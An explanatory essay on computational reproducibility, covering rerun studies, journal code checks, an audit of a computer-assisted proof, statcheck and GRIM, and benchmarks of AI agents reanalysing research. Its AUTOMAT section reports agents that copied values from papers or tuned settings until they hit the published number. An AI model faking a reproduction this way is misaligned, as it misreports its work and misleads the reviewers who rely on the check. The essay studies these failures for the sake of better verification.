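Even ordinary addition can give different results when code is re-run. Computers store most decimals approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Programs that split a sum across several processors may add the numbers in a different order each time. The difference is usually too small to notice, but a script that keeps only cases with a score of at most 0.6 would drop a case with the first total and keep it with the second.

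The comparison therefore needs a tolerance. The paper reported 8.0, so any average that rounds to 8.0 should pass. A check that is too strict will flag harmless differences, and one that is too loose will miss differences that matter.

Jon Claerbout's group at Stanford already used Make in the 1990s to rebuild the figures in its reports, but most researchers did not work this way. In *Better reporting for better research*, Kenall, Edmunds and colleagues (2015) recall that Phil Bourne found in 2013 that it took 280 hours to reproduce one computational biology paper from his own lab. By then the tools were improving. The notebook format now called Jupyter appeared in 2011, and Docker made containers popular from 2013. In 2019 the journal eLife combined these ideas in a demonstration article with figures that readers could regenerate and alter in a web browser, and it began offering the format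 to authors in 2020.

### How often does shared code run?

In a 2019 study, João Felipe Pimentel and colleagues collected about 1.4 million Jupyter notebooks from GitHub and tried to run about 864,000 of them. Roughly 24% ran without an error, and 4% reproduced their saved results. Among the main causes of failure were missing packages, missing files and references to names the code had never defined, which often happens when the author ran the pieces out of order. These figures are not an estimate for published research, because GitHub is full of homework, tutorials and abandoned experiments.

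Samuel and Mietchen (2022), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, looked only at notebooks connected to papers. They found 9,625, linked to 1,419 publications, and automatically ran as many as they could. The last column of the table shows the 245 notebooks with identical results as a share of the notebooks in each row.

| Stage | Notebooks | Share with identical results |
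|---|---|---|
| Found | 9,625 | 2.5% |
| Written in Python | 8,160 | 3.0% |
| Listed the packages they need in a standard file | 4,169 | 5.9% |
| All listed packages installed | 2,684 | 9.1% |
| Ran without an error | 396 | 61.9% |

These percentages measure different things, though any of them could be quoted as "the reproducibility rate". The 2.5% is the share of notebooks that a reader can reproduce automatically. It is far too low as an estimate of how many contain correct results, because the procedure never tested most of them, and a person could probably get many of the others to run with an afternoon's work. The 61.9% is closer to a measure of accuracy, but it covers only the few notebooks that ran, which may have been written with unusual care. The 151 notebooks that ran and gave different results most deserve a closer look.

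*A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, 2021) reports a similar exercise for more than 9,000 R files, from over 2,000 replication packages that researchers deposited in the Harvard Dataverse archive between 2010 and 2020. In a clean environment, 74% of the files crashed. Automatically correcting some common coding errors reduced this to 56%, so about a quarter of the crashes could be fixed without understanding the research. These percentages count only crashes, and a file that runs may still produce different numbers from those in the paper.

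### How often do the published numbers come back?

People who repair small problems as they go succeed much more often. The SCORE programme's teams worked this way and had a success rate of 74% across the 143 papers they assessed. The programme's printed paper, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), reports that they started with a random sample of 600 papers and could obtain or rebuild a dataset for only 182. As a share of the whole sample, the success rate is 17.5%.

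In the accepted manuscript of the same paper, whose figures differ slightly from the printed ones, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) argue that both percentages are useful. The lower one is the share of papers that an outsider could confirm with reasonable effort. The higher one is probably closer to the share whose authors reported their numbers accurately, because many papers with missing data would presumably have reproduced too.

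When the teams had both the data and the code, they reproduced about 63% of papers by running the code and doing little else. The rest needed more work or didn't reproduce at all.

SCORE's definition of "approximately" is generous. Effects had to fall within 15% of the original and p-values within 0.05. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Under this rule, a p-value of 0.08 would match one of 0.04, although only the lower one would count as statistically significant in most journals. When several teams tried the same claim, the rules for choosing between their results also favoured success. The figure of 54% for precise matches avoids the first problem, the wide margins.

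Economics and political science do better, at least in their leading journals. The Institute for Replication, an international network that organises re-analyses, tested 110 articles published in 12 such journals in 2022 or 2023. About 85% were computationally reproducible (Brodeur 2026, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*). The teams fixed paths and added missing packages without counting these problems as failures. In the remaining 15%, part of the data or code was missing, the code didn't run, or the results were inconsistent.

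All 12 journals require authors to share data and code, and the teams mostly picked their papers from shortlists, so Brodeur describes the 85% as a possible upper bound. The figure also depends on whether the teams started from raw or cleaned data. Nearly all the packages included a cleaned dataset, but only about 30% also had the raw data and the code that cleaned it. For the rest, nobody could check how the data was cleaned.

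*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026), from a newer project at the same institute, summarises 67 reports on 64 articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. Starting from the final dataset, 58.2% were fully reproducible. Starting from the raw data, only 28.4% were, and 37.3% could not be reproduced at all.

Raw data were fully available for less than half of the articles, so this gap doesn't mean the cleaning was wrong in all those cases. But cleaning includes decisions such as whom to exclude and how to combine answers into a score, and these can easily change a result. If the sleep researchers had dropped the 17-hour sleeper before they created the shared file, every later run would return 7.0 and no reader would know there was a tenth person.

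Clear documentation seems to help. Of the 16 packages with a README (a file of instructions) that the teams found clear, 14 were fully reproducible from the final data, compared with 14 of the 29 with an unclear README and 11 of the 22 with none. Brodeur and colleagues rightly warn that the groups are small and that people who write clear instructions may also write better code. But an unclear README apparently didn't help, so a journal that merely requires a README shouldn't expect much improvement in reproducibility.

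The person doing the checking can also cause a mismatch. For *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) had 85 teams reproduce the same study of immigration and policy preferences. Teams that received the original code confirmed 95.7% of the results, meaning that the effect had the same direction and fell on the same side of the significance cut-off. Teams with only a written description confirmed 89.3%. All the teams were working on the same study, so the disagreements come partly from their own mistakes or guesses.

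### Journals that run the code before publication

A journal can avoid many of these problems by running the code while the authors still have a reason to fix it. The American Journal of Political Science began doing this in 2015, when it hired an analyst for the purpose, according to *Half the Building Is Still Standing*, Saunders's commentary on the SCORE results. Most of the 12 journals in the Institute for Replication's study now have a data editor, who enforces the sharing rules and tests whether accepted papers reproduce. In those journals, the share of papers with a replication package rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor during that period, much of the improvement came within a year.

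Such checks are still uncommon elsewhere. Of the 62 journals in SCORE, 3.2% (two journals) ran them in 2018 and 19.4% (twelve) did by the middle of 2025. Miske and colleagues compared papers by the rules of the journals that published them:

| Journal's rules | Papers with data available | Precisely reproduced, of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 16.0% | 40.3% |
| Share data | 87.5% | 70.5% |
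| Share data and code | 66.2% | 71.9% |
| Share both, and the journal checks the results | 100.0% | 65.0% |

The big difference is between journals with some rule and journals with none. There is no sign here that a check improves on a sharing requirement, but too few journals ran checks at the time for the last row to show whether it does. The comparison is also between different fields, because most of the journals with rules were in economics and political science, where researchers may have had better habits anyway.

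A competent check probably makes code more likely to run, since an editor who finds a missing file can ask for it. Brodeur and colleagues recommend that journals request the package during revision, because the problems their teams found were already in print. They also want packages stored where nobody can change them without anyone noticing. Some of their teams found packages that seemed to have changed after publication, which makes it hard to know whether a discrepancy was there from the start.

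### Code that repeats its own mistakes

When re-running a paper's code on its data reproduces the published numbers, a reader learns that the authors didn't miscopy a figure from their output or take a table from an old version of the analysis. But re-running the code also repeats any mistakes in it.

Coding errors are common. The Institute for Replication's teams found them in about a quarter of the 110 economics and political science studies, including 26% of those in economics, not counting trivial problems such as missing packages. Brodeur thinks the true share is probably higher, because teams will have missed some errors and often had no cleaning code to inspect. In the Psychological Science project, 43.3% of reports found coding errors. The two projects used different protocols, so the higher figure doesn't show that psychologists write worse code.

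Many of these errors did not affect the conclusions. The more serious ones included large-scale duplication of observations, wrong labels on who had received the treatment, and statistical models that differed from the ones described in the article. Duplicates make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose a programme raises test scores by an average of 3 points, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 2. The effect divided by its standard error is 1.5, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so it isn't statistically significant. If every pupil appears twice in the file, the software counts each pupil as two, and the standard error shrinks to about 1.4. The ratio rises to 2.1, so the effect looks significant, and everyone who runs the package will get the same result.

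Another major error was an incomplete difference-in-differences model. This method estimates the effect of a policy by comparing the change in places that adopted it with the change elsewhere. Say that average weekly pay, in some currency, develops as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Region with the new law | 60 | 65 |
| Region without it | 50 | 52 |

Pay rose by 5 in the first region and by 2 in the second, so the law's estimated effect is 3. The model has to include a term for the first region already being richer before the law. If the programmer leaves that term out, the estimate is 13, which is the whole pay gap between the regions after the law. The code still runs without a warning because it calculates that gap correctly, even though the gap isn't the effect of the law.

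Rewriting the analysis from scratch is a stronger test, since new code doesn't carry over typing mistakes from the old code. The institute's teams did this for 23 studies, using different statistical software, and found major differences in three and minor ones in ten. Some differences may come from the software, because two programs can use different default settings for what seems to be the same method. And a second programmer who misreads the article the same way as the first will confirm the error. Still, 13 of 23 is a lot for studies from journals with such strict rules. Tools that look for inconsistent statistics, and AI agents that repair and re-run code, may reduce the work such tests require.

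### An audit that found eleven defects

Mathematics has the same problem when a proof depends on a calculation that no person could do by hand. In *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (2026), the mathematician Fan Zheng examines one such proof, published in Communications in Mathematical Physics in October 2025. The proof concerns an equation for small disturbances to a model of fluid flow, and other work on whether fluids can develop singularities relies on this proof. Part of the argument requires a certain function to stay positive at all times. MATLAB scripts published with the paper check the inequalities that are supposed to guarantee this. Zheng calls the scripts and their output a certificate because they should let a reader confirm the result without trusting the authors.

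The scripts use exact fractions, so rounding is not an issue. But Zheng found 11 defects that affect the proof, along with some harmless misprints.

One of them is a test that is five times too weak. The proof replaces an infinite sum with its first 5,000 terms and has to show that the neglected part is less than ½. By the paper's own formula, this requires

100 N² (a² + b²) < ¼,

where N is 5,000 and a and b are the last coefficients kept. The script has 20 in place of 100. With 20, the left-hand side is between 0.15 and 0.16, so the test passes. With 100, it is more than 0.75, and the test fails. A reader who runs the script will see it pass every time, on any computer and with any version of MATLAB.

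In another script, a loop should check the sign of each number in a list and raise a warning if one is wrong. The programmer left out the index:

```matlab
if bigcoeffsimple <= 0      % what the script tests
if bigcoeffsimple(j) <= 0   % what it should test
```

The condition in the upper line applies to the whole list at once, and MATLAB treats it as true only if it holds for every entry. The list should contain a block of positive numbers followed by a block of negative ones, such as 3, 1, −2, −5. If the list were 3, −1, 2, −5, the signs would be wrong, but the warning would not appear because the entries are neither all negative nor all positive. Zheng claims only that the script never checked the signs, not that they are wrong.

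A third script keeps 500 terms of a sum and allows an error of 0.0002 for the rest. Each of the next 11 terms is greater than 1/55,000, so those 11 alone add up to more than 0.0002, and the later terms increase the error further.

Comparing the code with the paper would have exposed only some of these defects. One equation in the paper has two signs reversed. Like the paper, the script adds a quantity that it should subtract, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. Zheng had to derive the equation again from its starting point to find it.

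Zheng distinguishes an audit from a rerun. An auditor asks whether the code computes the quantity the paper defines, and whether passing the code's test implies the inequality the proof needs. They also check that the calculation covers every case and carries its errors through to the end. Fixing a defect requires the same care. One script uses the 24th term of a sequence where it needs the 25th. Correcting the index isn't enough, because later steps used the wrong value and somebody has to recompute them all.

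Several of the bounds are false as stated, and others may be true but don't follow from the calculation. The published certificate therefore doesn't prove the theorem, though the theorem may well be true. Zheng did not examine the rest of the argument and plans to publish a corrected proof that relies less on computers.

Zheng's audit also needs checking, because it is a preprint by one person, who used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the code and compare it with the formulas. Checking the audit is much easier than checking the original paper. For example, one step in the paper uses 3 as the upper limit of a quantity, but the paper's own assumptions limit it only to 5/2 + 65/23, or about 5.3, a sum that readers can check by hand. For the main counterexamples, Zheng provides a few lines of code that use exact fractions. The journal's version repeats all the mathematical errors that Zheng found in the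 paper's preprint, and by 13 August 2026 the publisher had not linked a correction to it.

Zheng believes this is the first independent audit of its kind in analysis, the branch of mathematics that includes such equations. There are older examples elsewhere, such as a partial audit in 1982 that found wrongly handled cases in the computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map. Too few audits have been done to estimate how many other certificates have similar defects.

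A formal proof would have caught the weak test. Lean would have required a proof that passing the test implies the bound of ½, and the paper's formula doesn't give that bound with 20 in place of 100.

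## Can reanalysis be automated, and what does a match or mismatch show?

Few papers will get an audit as thorough as Zheng's, because the auditor has to understand both the code and the argument it supports. Programs can do part of this work. The simplest ones check only the paper's text for numbers that can't all be right. AI agents, which are AI models that can run commands and edit files, can also redo the analysis from the data.

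### P-values that don't fit

Suppose a psychology paper reports "t(28) = 1.70, p = .04". The t-value compares the size of an effect with its uncertainty, and 28 is the number of degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size. In an ordinary two-sided test, these two numbers determine the p-value, which should be .10. Either one of the three printed numbers is wrong or the authors used a different test.

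A free program called statcheck makes this comparison automatically. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues ran it on 30,717 articles from eight journals for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015). Statcheck converts an article to plain text, finds results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one. A mismatch counts as an inconsistency, or as a gross inconsistency if the two p-values fall on different sides of the usual .05 threshold, as in the example.

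Statcheck allows for rounding. If an article reports "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", the recomputed p-value is .055, which seems inconsistent with the reported result. But a printed 2.0 can stand for anything from 1.95 to 2.05, and the p-value for 2.05 is .0498, so statcheck accepts the result. If the article mentions a one-sided test (a test for an effect in one direction only) anywhere, statcheck also accepts p-values that would be right for such a test.

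Statcheck could read results in 16,695 of the articles. Half of these had at least one inconsistency, and one in eight had a gross one. The rates for individual p-values are much lower because one article usually contains many tests. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* gives them as 9.7% for inconsistencies and 1.4% for gross ones. Gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values that authors had reported as significant, perhaps because they are slower to notice a mistake that favours them.

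A flag doesn't identify which number is wrong. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found inconsistencies in 67 of 173 articles, after leaving out one extreme case with 15 inconsistent tests. One of those tests read "χ²(120) = 9.8, p = .002". With 120 degrees of freedom, the p-value would be almost exactly 1, but with one degree of freedom it would be about .0017, which rounds to .002. The authors may have reported the number of participants as the degrees of freedom, in which case the p-value was right.

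Some of statcheck's flags are false alarms. Researchers who run several tests often raise their p-values to compensate, for example from .01 to .03 after three tests. Statcheck recomputes .01 and flags the correct .03. Nuijten and colleagues compared the program with an earlier manual check of 49 articles. Statcheck read 67.5% of the results and flagged 7.2% of those as inconsistent, while the manual check had found 4.3% inconsistent. Corrections for multiple tests explained part of the gap. Most of the rest came from results reported as "p = .000", which statcheck counts as an error because a p-value can't be exactly zero.

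Estimates of statcheck's accuracy differ widely. In a 2017 postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), Schmidt calculated from 1,120 tests that 60.4% of the program's flags were right and that it caught only 51.8% of the real inconsistencies. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) found that 29 of 34 flags (85%) were right and that the program missed no inconsistencies.

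Much of the disagreement about misses comes from what each study counted. Schmidt included 435 tests that statcheck didn't recognise, whereas the security study covered 252 tests that gave all the numbers the program needs. Statcheck is good at checking what it can read, but it skips most tables and any result in an unusual format. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) points out that a typo can break the format, so the program may skip the results that most need checking. A clean report should therefore say how many tests the program read.

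### Averages that can't exist

The GRIM test works on averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 5. If 20 people answer a question, their answers add up to a whole number, and the average is that number divided by 20. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and 70 gives 3.50, so no total gives 3.47. A paper that reports an average of 3.47 for 20 answers has a mistake somewhere.

The test detects fewer errors as the number of answers grows. With 100 answers, the possible averages are 0.01 apart, so any average with two decimals could be right. If the 20 people answer five questions each and the paper averages all 100 answers, 3.47 is possible because it equals 347/100. The test also doesn't work for quantities that can take any value, such as reaction times.

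In *The GRIM test* (2016), Brown and Heathers, who devised the test, tried it on 260 recent psychology articles. Only 71 had averages they could test. Of those, 36 had at least one average that appeared impossible, and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles, received nine datasets, and confirmed reporting problems.

The arithmetic is certain, but it depends on knowing how many people answered. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the other 19 answers could add up to 66, and 66/19 is 3.47. The paper's only fault would then be that it didn't mention the missing answer. This is one reason an impossible average is not evidence of fraud. A possible average is also only weak evidence that the average is correct. The invented sleep study's wrong average of 8.0 hours passes, because ten whole numbers can have any average with one decimal.

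Both tests take so little effort that journals could run them on every submission. Even *statcheck is flawed by design* cites a comparison in which reporting errors fell at journals that had made statcheck part of peer review. But neither test can detect a wrong analysis if the authors reported its results accurately, so someone has to go back to the data to find those errors.

### An AI agent reanalyses 180 studies

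In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (June 2026) had AI agents reanalyse 180 studies from the SCORE programme. For each study, the agent received the paper, a dataset and a one-sentence claim, such as that one condition increases an outcome relative to another. It did not receive the original authors' code. It had to choose an analysis, write the code and report the result without copying any statistic from the paper.

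To compare such different studies, the researchers converted every result to Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary). If a programme raises the average test score from 50 to 52 and the standard deviation is 10, d is 0.2. A second analyst might leave out pupils who missed most of the lessons and find an average of 53, so d would be 0.3. The difference of 0.1 between the two results exceeds the study's strict tolerance of 0.05 but falls within its broad tolerance of 0.20, and both analysts would conclude that the programme works.

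The main model, Claude Opus 4.7, analysed each study five times. The researchers averaged the five effects and took a majority vote on the conclusion. Eleven studies produced no usable effect with this model, and the results for the others, along with those of two more models, were:

| Model | Effect within 0.05 | Effect within 0.20 | Same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 50% | 80% |
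| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 58% | 81% |
| GLM-5.1 | 31% | 55% | 83% |

The strict figure probably understates how often an agent can recover a published number. For some studies the original data weren't available, so the agent analysed data from a later replication, where a correct analysis can easily give a different effect. Averaging the runs can also hide successful ones. If four runs give exactly the published effect of 0.20 and one gives 0.60, the average is 0.28 and the study counts as a miss.

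The other two measures are easier to score well on than they look. If the published effect is 0.15, an agent that finds no effect is still within the broad tolerance. Every claim in the set is that an effect exists, so an agent that always agreed with the paper would score 100% on conclusions. Holtdirk and colleagues tested whether the agent was just being agreeable. It agreed with 77% of the conclusions when told to be sceptical and 82% when told to be supportive. This small difference is reassuring, but the test doesn't show whether the agent would recognise a false claim.

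### People who analyse the same data also disagree

Human analysts had already reanalysed 84 of the 180 studies, in a project where 507 people worked on 100 papers. Opus produced a usable effect for 82 of the 84. Its effect was within 0.05 of the original in 40% of these, and the average of the human analysts' effects was that close in 28%. With the broad tolerance, the rates were 65% for Opus and 66% for the human analysts. Opus reached the original conclusion in 95% of the studies, and the human analysts did in 83%.

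This doesn't mean the agent is the better analyst, because the people could choose any analysis they could defend, while the agent was instructed to follow the paper's methods section. The target was also the published number, which may not be right, so a better analysis by the people could count as a miss.

The effects the agent estimated correlated moderately with the published ones (0.46, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but hardly at all with the human analysts' (0.11). A few extreme results can distort a correlation, so the 0.11 may exaggerate the disagreement. Even so, two careful reanalyses of the same data can reach very different results. A claim such as "the programme improves learning" doesn't specify which pupils to include, which test to use as the outcome or what else to adjust for.

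Hiding the methods section from the agent made hardly any difference. The share of effects within 0.05 was 24% with the full paper, 24% without the methods and 22% with only the abstract. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the agent chooses its analysis mainly from the claim and the structure of the dataset. If so, the agent may not have carried out the analysis described in the paper, so a mismatch is weak evidence that the described analysis gives a different number.

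### Agents that run the authors' code

Other agents start from the code that the authors shared. REPRO-Bench contains 112 social science papers with their code and data. People have rated each paper's reproducibility from 1 (the main findings can't be reproduced) to 4 (everything can), and an agent has to give the same rating. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) splits the job among several agents based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One installs the software and works out what order to run the scripts in, another runs them and saves the results, and a third compares the results with the paper.

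PaperRepro gave the right rating to 44.6% of the papers, compared with 36.6% for the best earlier system. Zhang and colleagues then corrected problems in 13 of the benchmark's entries, which raised the score to 50.9%. That is only 5.4 percentage points higher than a program would score by giving every paper a 4, the top rating, without reading it. Such a program would score 45.5%, because 51 of the 112 papers in the corrected set have that rating.

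PaperRepro's verdicts are more useful if one only asks whether it considers a paper reproducible at all. The published percentages and failure counts for the original benchmark imply these totals:

| | People rated it reproducible (2–4) | People rated it irreproducible (1) |
|---|---|---|
| PaperRepro rated it reproducible | 60 | 3 |
| PaperRepro rated it irreproducible | 32 | 17 |

PaperRepro was right about only 17 of the 49 papers it classified as irreproducible. In 14 of the 32 false alarms it had failed to set up the software, and in seven it had chosen the wrong script or the wrong order. A newer model would probably raise fewer false alarms. PaperRepro was right about 60 of the 63 papers it classified as reproducible, partly because most of the papers were reproducible.

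Agents have become good at repairing code that doesn't run. For Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, the starting point was five studies whose R code reproduced the published results. They added errors to make 130 broken versions. In one approach, a model received the script and the error message, returned a corrected script, and had up to five attempts. In the other, an agent could explore the files and rerun the code for up to 20 minutes. A repair counted only if the output matched the original. With the same model, Qwen3-Coder, the success rates were:

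| Errors in the code | Prompts with full context | OpenCode agent | Claude Code agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong paths, missing packages, simple typos | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Missing variables, outdated packages, several errors at once | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Missing functions or steps of the analysis | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

Prompting worked better with stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 73.5% of the hardest cases when it had the paper and all the supporting scripts. GPT-4o repaired 42.9% of them with only the script and the error log, and 71.4% when it also had the paper and all the supporting scripts. Being able to explore and experiment helped Qwen3-Coder at every level of difficulty.

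The agents in this experiment could have opened the correct outputs, which were in the same container. Shah and colleagues read the agents' logs and found that none had looked at the outputs before finishing its repair, but they recommend keeping the outputs separate from the agents in future. All five studies were also known to reproduce, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would do with a paper whose published number is wrong.

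### The right number from the wrong data

Reanalysis is harder to automate in computational materials science, because a result may depend on days of simulation with specialised software. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents AUTOMAT, a benchmark of 85 claims from ten papers. The agent gets the claim and the paper, and for some claims also code, data or finished simulation results. An AI judge, given a correct procedure written by experts, scores the attempt from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as a success.

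Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 53%, and Codex with GPT-5.4 had the lowest, 23%. Kimi K2.5 and two systems built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 were in between. When agents had to reconstruct the whole procedure from the paper, all except the one with Opus had success rates near zero. When they had the essential code or data, the rates were between 37% and 71%.

The most common problem was an incomplete procedure, which affected 41% to 66% of attempts, depending on the system. Agents also used the wrong method, ran out of memory or cut a model's training from 3,000 rounds to 50. The judge's scores are approximate. On a sample of 40 attempts, they were within one point of the experts' scores 80% of the time, and a one-point difference can turn a failure into a success.

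Some failures looked like successes. In one case, an agent matched the published figure almost exactly but used a different subset of the data, so it had not tested the paper's conclusion. In others, the agent copied values from the paper into its code or adjusted settings until it got the target number. Huang and colleagues call this circular reasoning and report it in 7% of attempts with Opus 4.6 and 22% with Kimi K2.5. They warn that their labels for individual failures are only moderately reliable. Still, even a few such cases matter, because a check that compares only the final numbers would pass them.

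### What can a mismatch mean?

A mismatch can come from an error in the paper, an error by the agent or a reasonable difference in the analysis. In nine of Holtdirk and colleagues' runs, for example, an agent reported a statistic of 15 from one kind of test but labelled it as another. Converting the mislabelled statistic gave an effect of about 40,000 standard deviations. The researchers removed such runs, which were easy to spot because no real effect is that large. A mistake that turned 0.2 into 0.4 would be much harder to spot.

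Repeating a run helps catch random errors, but a model can misread the same variable in all five runs. Using a different model is a better test. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 agreed on whether the published effect could be recovered for 85% of the studies. If their successes had been independent, they would have agreed on only about 58%. Something about the studies seems to make some effects hard to recover, such as a vague claim, a problem with the replication data or an error in the paper. But models are also trained on similar material and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement alone doesn't prove that a paper is wrong.

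A mismatch is most informative when the authors' code produces it without repairs, because the agent has made no choices of its own. If the agent wrote its own analysis, a person has to find where the two analyses diverge. This is fairly quick if the agent has recorded its choice of outcome, sample, model and adjustments.

### What can a match mean?

When an agent's result matches the paper, the simplest explanation is that the published number is right, but both results may also share an error. An agent that writes new code still uses the original dataset. If some pupils appear in that dataset more than once, for example, the agent will repeat the paper's misleadingly precise result unless it looks for duplicates.

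The agent may also have seen the answer. In Holtdirk and colleagues' main experiment, it had the full paper, including the results. When they separately asked Opus what it remembered about the studies, it claimed to know 14 of the 180 papers, and none of the effects it recalled was within even the broad tolerance. The agent also scored 22% with only the abstract, which is further evidence that copying didn't drive the results, since an abstract rarely contains the exact statistic.

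None of their conditions gave the agent the methods but hid the results, though that arrangement would be the most useful for verification. The agent would have to commit to an analysis before seeing the published number, so it couldn't steer towards it. Hiding the results matters even more when an agent repairs code. An agent that keeps editing until the output matches the paper may change a correct script to reproduce a wrong number, much as an AI translator can turn a flawed written proof into a correct one in Lean.

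Authors who know which agent a journal uses could also run it in advance and submit whichever analysis it confirms. Holtdirk and colleagues mention this risk, and add that AI makes it easier to try many analyses and report the most attractive one. A match would then show that the result can be recovered from the data, but it would not reveal the less favourable analyses.

### Why can't the scores be pooled?

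It's tempting to average these studies into a single figure for how well AI can reproduce research. But they measure different things:

| Study | What the agent gets | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtdirk and colleagues | Paper and data | Effect within 0.05 of the published one | 34% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Paper, data and code | Same rating as people gave | 50.9% |
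| Shah and colleagues | Paper, data and broken code | Output identical to the original | 96.3% on the easiest errors |
| Huang and colleagues | Paper, sometimes with code, data or results | At least 4 out of 5 from an AI judge | 53% |

An agent can succeed on REPRO-Bench by correctly reporting that a paper can't be reproduced. AUTOMAT has no such cases, because its experts selected claims they considered reproducible.

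Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026) that the field lacks a shared definition of the task. They point to PaperBench, where agents have to reproduce AI research without the authors' code and each paper has its own scoring scheme. They propose describing every study as hypotheses linked to experiments, results and interpretations. An agent's score would then be how much of this structure it could reproduce.

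They tested whether an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could extract this structure from 20 AI papers, and asked the original authors to correct its output. The model captured every element, at least roughly, in 75% of the papers. But about 70% of the individual experimental results were missing or wrong, often because they appeared only in graphs. The proposal is sensible, but a common score would first need a reliable list of the numbers to reproduce, and a person still has to check that list.

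### When does a paper deserve the label?

Two kinds of match justify calling a result verified, each under its own label:

- **"Reproduced with the authors' code"** is justified if the code runs on the archived data and an ordinary program, rather than the agent, finds that the output agrees with the paper within a tolerance set in advance. An agent may fix paths and packages if a record of its edits shows that it left the analysis alone.
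- **"Matched by independent reanalysis"** is justified if the agent worked from the data and the methods without seeing the results, used the sample and variables that the paper describes, and came close to the published number.

A pass from statcheck or GRIM doesn't justify either label, though it can support a much narrower one, such as "p-value consistent with its test statistic". Agreement on the conclusion alone isn't enough either, because an agent can agree by default. If the agent could see the answer, even a close match isn't enough unless a person has reviewed its code.

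A person should review mismatches, starting with cases where the authors' unaltered code contradicts their paper. Gross inconsistencies and impossible averages come next, because an author can often resolve them in minutes by checking the original output. A mismatch that appears with several models deserves a closer look than one from a single run. If the agent never got the code to work, the paper's status should stay the same, and the journal can try again with a better agent or ask the authors for the missing files.

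## Which kinds of research can be verified in these ways?

A check can verify a research claim only if three conditions hold:

- Somebody can write the claim as a formal statement or as the output of a computation.
- The inputs are available. For a proof, these are the definitions and earlier theorems it uses. For an analysis, they are the data, the code and the software.
- Passing the check would establish the whole claim and not just a part of it.

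"The average in this file is 8.0" meets all three conditions if the file is public. "People sleep eight hours a night" fails the last one, because no calculation on ten people's answers can establish it. Nearly every paper contains some narrow claims like the first, so fields differ mainly in how closely those claims match the ones readers care about.

| Field | What a check can cover | What a pass certifies | What people still have to judge |
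|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Theorems and proofs | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether it means the same as the written theorem, and whether the theorem matters |
| Software | A program's behaviour, compared with a formal specification | The proved parts meet the specification | Whether the specification is right, and whether the unproved parts work |
| Cryptography | Security proofs | The security claim follows from the stated assumptions | Whether real attackers fit the assumptions, and whether products follow the design |
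| Theoretical physics | Derivations from a model | The result follows from the model | Whether the model describes nature |
| Data-based science | Calculations on a dataset | The published numbers follow from the data and code | Whether the data are genuine, measure the right thing and support a causal claim |
| Machine learning | Training runs and test scores | The code gives the reported results | Whether the experiments answer the question |
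| Laboratory work | Calculations on recorded measurements | The published numbers follow from the records | Whether a new experiment would give the same result |

### Mathematics and the limits of the library

Pure mathematics comes closest to meeting all three conditions, because mathematicians already state their claims precisely and a proof establishes the whole theorem. The inputs are the hard part, because a formal proof can use only concepts and theorems that somebody has formalized. If Lean's library lacks any that a proof needs, researchers have to formalize them first.

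In 2020 Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, lacked some undergraduate topics even though Lean could already handle some advanced ones. Hartnett's *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* describes how three mathematicians used Lean to define perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze invented and which helped him win a Fields Medal. The definition drew on more than 3,000 others. But Lean had no complex analysis, the calculus of complex numbers, which many undergraduates learn. Patrick Massot, one of the three, called this "a bit ridiculous". Mathlib now has enough complex analysis to state the Riemann Hypothesis.

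The formal library Mathlib covers algebra well, but even there it stops short of research level. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam. Of these, 38 required definitions that Mathlib lacked, an average of 2.4 per problem.

Their project also shows roughly how much work it takes to write formal statements without proofs. Five specialists formalized these 100 problems and 100 easier ones in five workshops of more than five hours each, and two reviewers then spent more than 20 hours each on corrections. If all five specialists attended every workshop, that comes to at least 165 hours of expert work, or about 50 minutes per statement. Few people know both the mathematics and Lean well enough to do this work.

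Formalizing results about the equations of fluid flow takes more groundwork. Wang (2026), in *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean*, formalized a standard theorem that, in two dimensions, any starting flow with finite energy in a bounded region has a solution for all later times. The solution is weak, meaning that the equations hold on average rather than at every point. Mathlib supplied general theory about integrals and infinite-dimensional spaces, but Wang had to construct the spaces of flows that neither compress nor expand, prove that approximate solutions in them converge to a limit, and show that the limit satisfies the equations.

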